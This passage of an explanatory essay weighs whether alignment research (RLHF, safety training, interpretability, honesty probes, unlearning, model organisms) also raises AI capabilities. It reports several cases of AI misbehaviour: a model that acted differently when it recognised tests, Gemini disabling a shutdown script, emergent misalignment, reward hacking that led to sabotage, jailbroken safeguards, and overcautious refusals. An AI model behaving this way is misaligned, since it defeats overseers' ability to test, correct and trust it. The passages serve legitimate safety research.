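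RLHF also took little computation. GPT-3's pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations per second for a day). Fine-tuning the largest model on written answers took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of pre-training. These figures don't include the labellers' pay. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. That is good news for alignment, but it could also give a company with no interest in alignment a reason to use RLHF to improve its product.

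### Anthropic's small and large models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights. Crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers in some conversations. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer. The researchers then averaged the models' scores on seven public tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

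Models with fewer than about 10 billion weights scored lower after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights scored higher than before on questions given without examples, and about the same when the prompt included examples. RLHF had therefore raised the ability that the larger models showed without examples, but not what they could do with a good prompt. One possible reason for the small models' losses is that crowd workers had mostly rated answers written by 52-billion-weight models, and these ratings may have suited large models better.

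An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), found much the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted models to be helpful, honest and harmless before giving them the test questions. In one set of tests, small models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did better. On a separate language test, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size. Because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the gains came entirely from eliciting abilities the models already had.

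Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models that Anthropic had already trained on program code. The human ratings contained hardly any code, yet the larger models got better at writing it. The largest model's success rate rose both on a single attempt and within 100 attempts. Although this looks like a gain in latent ability, the model may already have had the ability before RLHF, since putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

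Training against harm made Anthropic's models less useful. Some early versions recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. When crowd workers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only to be helpful. This loss of usefulness came from what the raters rewarded, and a developer could avoid it by leaving out the training against harm.

A researcher who tested RLHF only on a model with 3 billion weights would have seen its scores fall and missed the gains in larger models. Bai and colleagues warn that doing alignment work only on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

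Some later papers describe the losses as unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. It reports a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but a slight loss remained. Anthropic's larger models are a counterexample. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests, since InstructGPT also got worse at translation and reading comprehension but ended up scoring higher on HellaSwag, one of Anthropic's seven tests.

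### Three kinds of alignment tax

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, separates three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation the aligned model needs to make up the loss. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, though by his definition it should be 30%, because one of the four answers is not extra.

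A *development tax* is the money and effort that alignment takes. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Since its training used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pre-training, most of that money probably went on people's work. Later methods have reduced the development tax. For example, *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop.

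A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before a developer can release the aligned model. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse its code and data.

Only the performance tax concerns what a model can do. A hundred people could work on a method for a year without changing the model's abilities. Within performance, Leike separates scores on standard tests from what he calls usability. He thinks models like InstructGPT had a strongly negative usability tax, meaning they became more useful, since most of OpenAI's customers preferred them to base models of similar size. This gain existed alongside the losses in the table above. He adds that content restrictions can reduce usability if a model refuses legitimate requests.

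Leike cares about these taxes because a high one discourages companies from using alignment methods. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market. He would accept a much higher tax on AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. If the computation for that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

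### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers were wrong to expect safe AI to cost more than unsafe AI of equal ability. Its main example is RLHF. The companies with the most capable models all adopted it, which the authors attribute to competition rather than fear of catastrophe. They also say GPT-4 was far more useful and far better aligned than its base model. A commenter replied that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing here, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. In this commenter's view, there would be a real alignment tax if the base model showed great competence when prompted exactly right and the aligned model never did. Comparing how useful the two models are does not show whether the aligned model lost that latent ability.

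The authors also cite o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way.

The argument grew partly out of a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% rejected the idea that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, roughly two thirds also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

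These answers do not show that alignment researchers welcome capability gains. The first statement would forbid any project with even a tiny chance of advancing capabilities, so someone can reject it and still want to avoid most such gains. The support for a pause suggests that many respondents hold roughly that view. The survey also covers only opinions, so it does not show how often alignment projects have advanced capabilities.

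One commenter objected that the idea of a negative tax conflates whether alignment work makes AI better on average with how much harder it is to build a safe advanced AI than a dangerous one. To use made-up numbers, if a dangerous system takes 100 units of work and a safe one takes 150, an alignment method that makes AI generally better might reduce these to 80 and 130. The tax would be negative, but the safe system would still take 50 more units than the dangerous one, and the dangerous one would arrive sooner. The commenter therefore thought it hasty to call a negative tax good news.

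The authors accepted the distinction and said they were most interested in methods that inherently improve safety and capabilities together, so that even a company that cared only about capabilities would have to adopt them. RLHF meets this description only in part, because such a company could adopt it and leave out the training against harm. Another commenter doubted that telling raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm would reduce capabilities. Anthropic's results support that doubt, since crowd workers who judged helpfulness preferred the models trained for helpfulness alone.

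### Safety training on reasoning models

Much of the work on alignment taxes in the last two years has concerned reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. For these models, researchers often call the cost a "safety tax", usually meaning that a model reasons less well after it learns to refuse harmful requests.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effect of safety training on s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version, the same short reasoning preceded every refusal. In the other, the examples came from a data set called SafeChain and contained long reasoning. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of advanced science questions, and used another model to judge their answers to 1,000 new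 harmful questions.

| Model | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model to reason more than tripled its rate of harmful answers. Training it afterwards on short refusals made it much safer, but its accuracy fell below what it had been before the reasoning training. Training on long refusals instead lowered its accuracy by 7 points, and it still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions.

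These are losses of elicited ability, and accuracy scores alone cannot show whether the models lost the underlying ability too. The short-refusal training took about ten minutes on eight processors, and all its examples contained the same brief reasoning, so the model may have learned to stop thinking early rather than lost the ability to think. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered much of their locked models' hidden performance with one good demonstration, and a similar method might restore performance here.

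Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same starting model, using only the science questions. Training on short refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Training on long refusals lowered LIMO's score by 8 points and made it no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model, lost only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Because the long refusals had come from a related DeepSeek model, Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what a model would have written anyway. The researchers who made SafeChain had reported that training on it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found no such improvement.

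*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several later attempts by other researchers to avoid the tax. Some researchers build safety examples that prompt a model to use what it already knows about harm. Others freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning while they do the safety training. One group found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that short refusals did the most damage, but those refusals all repeated one fixed passage, which may have mattered more than their length.

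*SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for safety training. Its researchers first teach a model to reason about safety, then select training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally reward the model for answers that pass several automatic checks. Moderate difficulty suits this training because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. The paper defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from just before safety training to just after it. Methods that avoid this tax aim to preserve an ability the model already had, so they can succeed without adding any capability.

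The size of the tax depends on that starting point. Training on long refusals lowered s1.1-32B's score by 7 points, but left it nearly 16 points above the model that existed before any reasoning training. If a developer ran both kinds of training and reported only the overall change, there would seem to be no tax.

### The same training with a different reward

Developers also adapt RLHF, an alignment method, to train reasoning models. If they replace the reward model in its third step with an automatic check of mathematical answers, the same procedure trains the model to do mathematics without using people's preferences.

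According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards to improve the reasoning of R1, which it released in January 2025. A later stage of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful while also refining its reasoning, so the alignment stage was partly capability training by design. The model was still easy to misuse after this training. In a test that Huang and colleagues cite, automatically generated prompts got past R1's safeguards every time.

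In these examples, the reward largely determined what the training improved. In the runs by Cai and colleagues, rewarding correct answers substantially raised single-attempt success in mathematics but hardly raised latent ability. Rewarding InstructGPT for answers that people liked made it more useful but lowered some of its test scores. RLHF researchers can therefore ask which part of the method they are improving. A better set of refusals to harmful requests is unlikely to help anyone teach a model mathematics, but a more stable or efficient way to run the reinforcement learning would help teach both refusals and mathematics.

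## Kinds of work that try to leave the model no more capable

A researcher who does not want to improve a training method can pick a project that doesn't try to make the model more capable. She might test a model, study its internals, work on its honesty, remove one of its abilities, or give it a flaw on purpose. Her model may end up no more capable, but others can still use what she learned to build a better one.

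### Measuring a model without training it

In an evaluation, the researcher writes tasks, runs a model on them and scores the results. The model's weights don't change.

SWE-bench is a well-documented example. Each task gives the model the code of a real open-source program and a description of a fault to fix. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI used the benchmark as part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks. The ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

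Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. One hidden test, for example, required a warning message with exact wording that the task description never mentioned. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. The company rejected 68.3% of them and kept 500 of the rest. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

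Evaluators can also raise a model's score without training it, by improving its scaffold, the software that feeds the model files and carries out its commands. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. An evaluator needs a good scaffold to find out how much harm a model could do, but publishing it gives everyone a more capable coding agent.

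A benchmark can also become a target. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's benchmark became a standard part of announcements of new models. The best score had reached 80.9%, but OpenAI no longer trusted the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the descriptions, so they had seen parts of the test during training.

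This doesn't show that any company trained on the test on purpose, since the tasks come from public code that developers already use for training. It also doesn't show that coding models improved faster because OpenAI cleaned up the benchmark. SWE-bench already had a public leaderboard, and companies had plenty of commercial reasons to want models that can program.

A researcher has some control over what her test leads companies to work on. If she measures how often a model lies to its users, a company that tries to improve its score will at least be working to reduce lying. But the company could train the model to pass her test while the model still lies in situations the test doesn't cover. Some alignment researchers therefore want to hold back some of their tests. OpenAI recommends protecting public tests with passwords and filtering out training data that contains the marker strings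 some researchers put in their test files.

### Reading what happens inside a model

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one.

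Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a way to make the tests informative again. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for a prompt about being in a test and for a prompt about talking to a real user. The difference between the two lists is a *steering vector*, which roughly represents "this is a test". They then ran the alignment tests again and subtracted the vector from the model's activations as it worked:

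new activations = old activations − strength × (activations for "test" − activations for "real user")

When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They learned this about a leading model without changing its weights or making it better at any task.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the months after ChatGPT's release that interpretability had barely affected capabilities. He couldn't name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it. Other alignment researchers agreed but were less reassured. They suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was not yet good enough to be useful for much at all. If so, the capability gains would come at about the same time as the safety benefits.

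They also described several ways those gains could arise. A discovery about how models work could directly suggest a better design, or inspire someone else to look for one. Interpretability tools could also speed up ordinary development, because a developer who can see whether a model has learned some concept doesn't have to guess what to change next.

### An architecture that interpretability helped to design

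The best-known example of such inspiration is H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a network layer that a Stanford-led group published in December 2022.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. To predict the next token (a word or part of a word), attention compares the current token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of the text:

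*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the summary and *y*ᵢ is the output. The matrices **A**, **B**, **C** and **D** are usually learned in training. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

Researchers at Anthropic found "induction heads" in transformers, parts of the attention mechanism that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The researchers argued that these heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks related to this finding to work out what state space models were missing. In the "induction head" task, a model has to recall the token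 that followed a special marker. In "associative recall", it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and has to answer "2".

Existing state space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably remember what had followed a particular event or compare tokens far apart in a text. They designed H3 to do both. In simplified form, its output is

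**Q** ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V** )

where **Q**, **K** and **V** are three versions of the input and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. In the example, **K** marks the places where "a" occurs. The shift layer delays this mark by one step so that it lines up with the "2". Multiplying by **V** lets the "2" through, and the diagonal layer stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, multiplying by **Q** releases the stored "2".

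The table shows accuracy on the two tasks for small test models and perplexity on web text for language models with about 125 million weights. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Type of layer | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
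| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

An interpretability finding therefore helped people design a better language model, or at least a much better state space model. But the version that beat the transformer owed most of its lead to two added attention layers. Adding them to the older Gated State Spaces model already brought its perplexity down to 19.8, and using H3 instead lowered it by only another 0.2. Much of the paper's work on speed was also ordinary engineering for graphics processors.

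People disagree about how much this case matters. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thought it should hardly change anyone's mind, because nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks work less well than using more computation. However, Mamba, a 2023 design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, builds on the H3 layer, and IBM and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is unclear how much of this depended on the induction heads work, since associative recall was already a known test and the H3 team might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper.

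*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits interpretability with much more, arguing that years of studying attention, including the unusually large values that appear in it, led to many fundamental improvements. Much of that study was informal analysis by people trying to improve models, which the essay counts as interpretability. Hendrycks was talking about a narrower field, so both could be right about what interpretability has contributed so far. For the researcher, the essay's examples are a warning that understanding a widely used component can help people improve it.

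### Judging interpretability by its use on current models

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It now chooses problems that it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which can be tested on current models and stand in for a goal that can't be tested yet. For example, making Sonnet 4.5 stop acting as if it were in a test stands in for doing the same with future models.

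The team changed direction partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, ideally ones that people can understand. The team spent much of 2024 on them. At first it tried to make the features reproduce the activations more accurately, but Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it used the features for actual tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

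Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of math problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

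This way of working gives better evidence that a method has an effect, but it may also make capability gains more likely. A method that can find and change a concept in a leading model may help a developer fix a product as well as run a safety test. The choice of task matters, since a better way to expose hidden misbehaviour has fewer commercial uses than a better way to correct mistakes in code. Nanda has written elsewhere that he would be sad if interpretability became a field where people gained status by making models better.

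*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the new standard selects for work that wins on the chosen measure, even if it explains little, because interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones that don't look inside the model. The DeepMind team would presumably answer that a proxy task can itself test understanding, since a researcher can use her explanation of a model to make a falsifiable prediction and then check it.

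### Honesty without truthfulness, and calibration without accuracy

Making a model truthful takes capability as well as safety work, because a truthful model has to get things right. Hendrycks divides truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs about the world), calibration (reporting those beliefs with the right degree of confidence), and honesty (reporting what one actually believes). He counts accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals.

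After honesty training, the model that repeats a wrong painkiller dose from a web forum should give the right dose only if it already represents that dose as correct. Otherwise it will still give the wrong dose, without being dishonest. The training adds no medical knowledge.

To work on honesty, a researcher needs some way to find out what a model "believes". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, read it from the activations. They turned each question into a statement and its opposite, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". They then trained a small probe, a separate function that takes the model's activations and outputs a probability that a statement is true. It never saw the correct answers. Training only reduced this loss:

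(*p*(statement) − (1 − *p*(opposite)))² + min(*p*(statement), *p*(opposite))²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both statements a probability of one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. It also stayed accurate when a prompt led a model to give wrong answers.

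Hendrycks gave this paper as an example of honesty research with no general capability externality. The language models did stay the same, but the paper's main result is an increase in accuracy, because the probe recovered some correct answers that the models did not ordinarily give. This slightly increases what people can get out of a model without increasing its latent ability. Such a probe could also detect something other than the model's beliefs, such as what a typical person would say.

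Calibration is easier to separate from accuracy. If a model answers 100 questions, assigns 90% confidence to each answer and gets 60 right, a researcher can train it to assign 60% instead. Its confidence then matches its accuracy, but it still gets 60 right. Researchers often measure the mismatch by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. In this example, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.

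OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that post-training, including RLHF, made GPT-4's calibration much worse but barely changed its exam performance. Its calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074, while its average score over a range of exams went from 73.7% to 74.0%. A method that restored the calibration would therefore not necessarily make the model better at exams.

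Better confidence estimates can still make a model much more useful. Take the model that solves an algebra problem in 5 of 100 attempts. If it reported 5% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but this wouldn't help anyone pick out the right answers. If it instead gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, a customer could ask for 100 attempts, keep the most confident one and almost always be right. A developer could also use the confidence as a reward in further training on tasks whose answers nobody can check.

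### Removing an ability

Someone worried about misuse may want a model to know less about, say, how to make a biological weapon. In *unlearning*, a researcher takes a finished model and trains it to do badly on certain text while keeping its performance elsewhere. A simple version minimises

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where λ sets how strongly the training pushes towards forgetting. In *data filtering*, she removes the unwanted text before pre-training, so the model never learns from it.

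Unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning and fine-tuned them on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The fine-tuning recovered 88% of the models' original accuracy on other such facts, which could not be inferred from the first set. This suggests that unlearning had reduced the models' elicited ability but left most of their latent ability in place.

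Filtering a model's pre-training data seems to keep knowledge out more durably than adding safeguards later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtered models resisted this over ten times better than models with safeguards added after pre-training.

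Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered individual tokens out of the training data, which removed as much medical ability as filtering out whole documents but reduced other abilities less. The method worked better on larger models. For the largest model they trained, filtering reduced medical ability about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000.

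O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. Filtering could also help people improve models. Developers already choose training text carefully to get better performance, and a classifier that finds medical text accurately enough to remove it could help someone collect more of it instead.

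Filtering also requires pre-training a new language model, which is expensive. A model with 6.9 billion weights was far less capable than the leading models of 2025, so training one adds little to what the best systems can do. It is less clear that the work counts as alignment research, because removing a model's knowledge of pathogens reduces the harm it can do with them but doesn't make it more inclined to do what its developers intend.

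### Building a flaw in order to study it

Medical researchers give mice a disease to study it. Alignment researchers do something similar with "model organisms", which are models they deliberately train to have a particular flaw. This lets them study the flaw before it appears on its own, and they know how they caused it.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

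To find out why, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not the cause. The assistant's implied intentions seem to have mattered.

Nobody would pay for the misaligned model, and its training aimed to make it worse. But researchers study the flaw to find a remedy, which can be useful to developers. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's good behaviour. Anthropic found a more natural version of the problem that year. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in other ways, and one tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Telling the model during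 training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour. This improves safety, but it also lets a company keep using exploitable training tasks that it might otherwise have had to fix or drop.

A flaw that researchers deliberately put into a model may differ from one that develops by itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that constructed model organisms may have odd quirks that tell us little about other models, and asks for a stronger justification before anyone works on them. It does approve of using them to practice detecting problems. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. Three found it. Researchers can score such an exercise only if somebody knows the right answer, which nobody does for an ordinary model.

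### Does making a product more valuable count?

Hendrycks listed research areas that he thought reduced risk without adding general capabilities. They included most work on withstanding adversarial inputs, detecting hidden behaviours triggered by a secret signal, noticing unusual inputs, interpretability, and honesty. Christiano replied that most of this work would make AI products more valuable if it worked. Companies hold back from many uses of AI because it is unreliable, so making it more robust in practice removes an obstacle. He thought this was even more true of honesty, because confident false statements were a major reason for a company like Google not to deploy a model. He granted that interpretability doesn't always have a large effect, but thought the effect was often far from zero.

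Hendrycks answered that by general capabilities he meant things like reasoning, planning, prediction and efficiency, which help with nearly every task, rather than commercial value. Training an image-recognition model to withstand adversarial inputs, for instance, makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. He accepted that safer systems are more likely to be deployed and that this might make dangerous AI arrive sooner, but he thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. If robustness research ever became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, he thought many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move on to something else.

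Much of this dispute is about what "capabilities" means. Christiano is describing a gain in usefulness and Hendrycks is denying a gain in general ability, and a project could produce the first without the second. Christiano complained that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and he thought the case for avoiding capability gains was especially weak under that definition.

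They also disagreed about how to choose projects, and here the difference is real. Hendrycks thought researchers should aim for as little capability gain as possible, and measure it. He did not trust them to weigh the benefits against the costs, because they have strong incentives to find that their own work is worthwhile. Christiano wanted them to do exactly that weighing. He suggested judging a project by

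safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

where *X* says how bad it is to speed AI up. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration then scores 10 − *X*, and a project with 1 unit of safety and no acceleration scores 1. The first is better unless *X* is more than 9. Hendrycks's rule would choose the second, whatever the value of *X*.

His rule is sensible for someone who can't estimate these quantities even roughly, but following it means giving up a lot if most of the valuable work has some commercial use. Christiano thought most of it does, because customers also care about the existing problems he wanted researchers to solve.

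### Which model to use

The researcher can also choose a small, old, open model. It is cheap, she can examine its weights, and others can repeat her work. The leading models will probably already have any ability she adds to it by accident.

But some problems don't occur in small models, or look different there. In Anthropic's early RLHF experiments, for example, small models lost general ability and large ones did not. Nanda says that the work on Sonnet 4.5 was possible only because models had become much more capable, and that nobody could have studied that behaviour properly a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* groups very small language models, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, with toy models, and says that researchers need a stronger reason to use them.

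The best model for studying a problem can change, because once someone has found the problem in a large model, others may be able to study it in a small one. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment most clearly in GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time. A few months later, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with only half a billion weights by training them on bad medical advice and similar text (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

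Some companies go further and argue that safety researchers need to *build* frontier models, the most capable of their time. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods only work on large models. Christiano found debate and similar methods disappointing on GPT-3, which gives the second claim some support.

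Christiano nevertheless thought that people should not scale up to study safety sooner. He thought they should do the research that works at the current scale, look for ways to detect problems earlier, and prepare experiments for the more capable models that will come anyway. One reason was that someone who scales up is deliberately increasing capability, so the externality is much larger than when the increase is a side effect. The other was that people who start work early on a new kind of model mostly gain the easy discoveries, which would still be there if they waited. He said the question was complicated and his view was only a best guess.

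His argument is compatible with studying the newest models, because the researcher can study one that a company has already trained without making anything larger. In practice, her access is limited. Companies usually let outsiders send prompts to their best models, and sometimes fine-tune them, but rarely let them see the activations. So she can run an evaluation on the newest model fairly easily, but she will probably need an open one for interpretability.

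Paying to use a company's model also gives the company a little money, and reporting a flaw may help it improve a product. Both effects are usually much smaller than the effect of helping to train the model.

### Whether to publish

Christiano distinguished between doing research and drawing attention to it. He thought ChatGPT caused so much excitement because OpenAI let anyone use it for free. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before then and used it for research without attracting much notice, even though the company believed showing it off would help raise money. A researcher can make a similar choice by publishing her findings without releasing the model or the code that makes it easy to use.

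Keeping the findings private as well has serious drawbacks. Alignment researchers need to build on one another's work, and newcomers can't do that with papers that circulate only among friends. Authors also get criticism when they publish, and they tend to check their work more carefully if they know strangers will read it. Academics need publications to keep their jobs.

However, nobody can take back a finding once it is online, and most machine learning researchers are more interested in capabilities than in alignment. The fact that earlier papers did no harm is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because a few papers have most of the effect.

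A researcher can publish in stages, for example by sending a draft to a few people she trusts, then posting it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, and only later submitting it to a conference. The alignment researchers who suggested this thought that a new example of a known phenomenon carries very little risk, and that methods for detecting something in a model usually carry little. They were more worried about basic discoveries that could change how people design or train models. The work on induction heads was one such discovery, and the team that designed H3 read it.

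Nanda thinks the choice of what to research matters more than the choice to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, he thinks the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He also thinks beginners worry about this far too much, since a first project is very unlikely to have a large effect, good or bad. Another researcher argued for more secrecy because he expected that anyone who understood language models well enough to detect deception reliably would also know how to make much better ones. He wanted alignment groups to agree on rules for confidential sharing before they reached that understanding.

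Choosing narrower questions is one alternative to secrecy. A critic of open-ended interpretability pointed out that people had used Anthropic's general study of transformers to design new architectures, while a more targeted attempt to find and change a model's values had led to a method for steering its behaviour. He therefore wanted researchers to study what models value and publish only the results relevant to that question. Another commenter replied that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought of yet. The steering method also has uses beyond values, since a developer can change a model's style or level of detail with it just as easily.

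## Checking whether a safety result is a capability gain

Suppose the researcher has trained a model to be honest, and its score on a truthfulness test has risen from 50% to 60%. The model may now report what it believes more often, or it may know more. To find out which, she can fill in a checklist about her project, look up how closely scores on the test correlate with capability in other models, compare her model with a copy that lacks the honesty training, or give both copies many attempts at the same problems. These checks are listed from weakest evidence to strongest, but the stronger ones address narrower questions.

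### A checklist that authors fill in themselves

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines capability externalities by comparing three models. A researcher starts with model A and tries to improve its safety score. She may end up with model B, which has a better safety score and the same general capabilities, or with model C, which is better on both. The additional capability in C is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider such a gain bad in itself. A more intelligent model can avoid some accidents but can also do more damage, so the safety improvement over A is less clear for C than for B.

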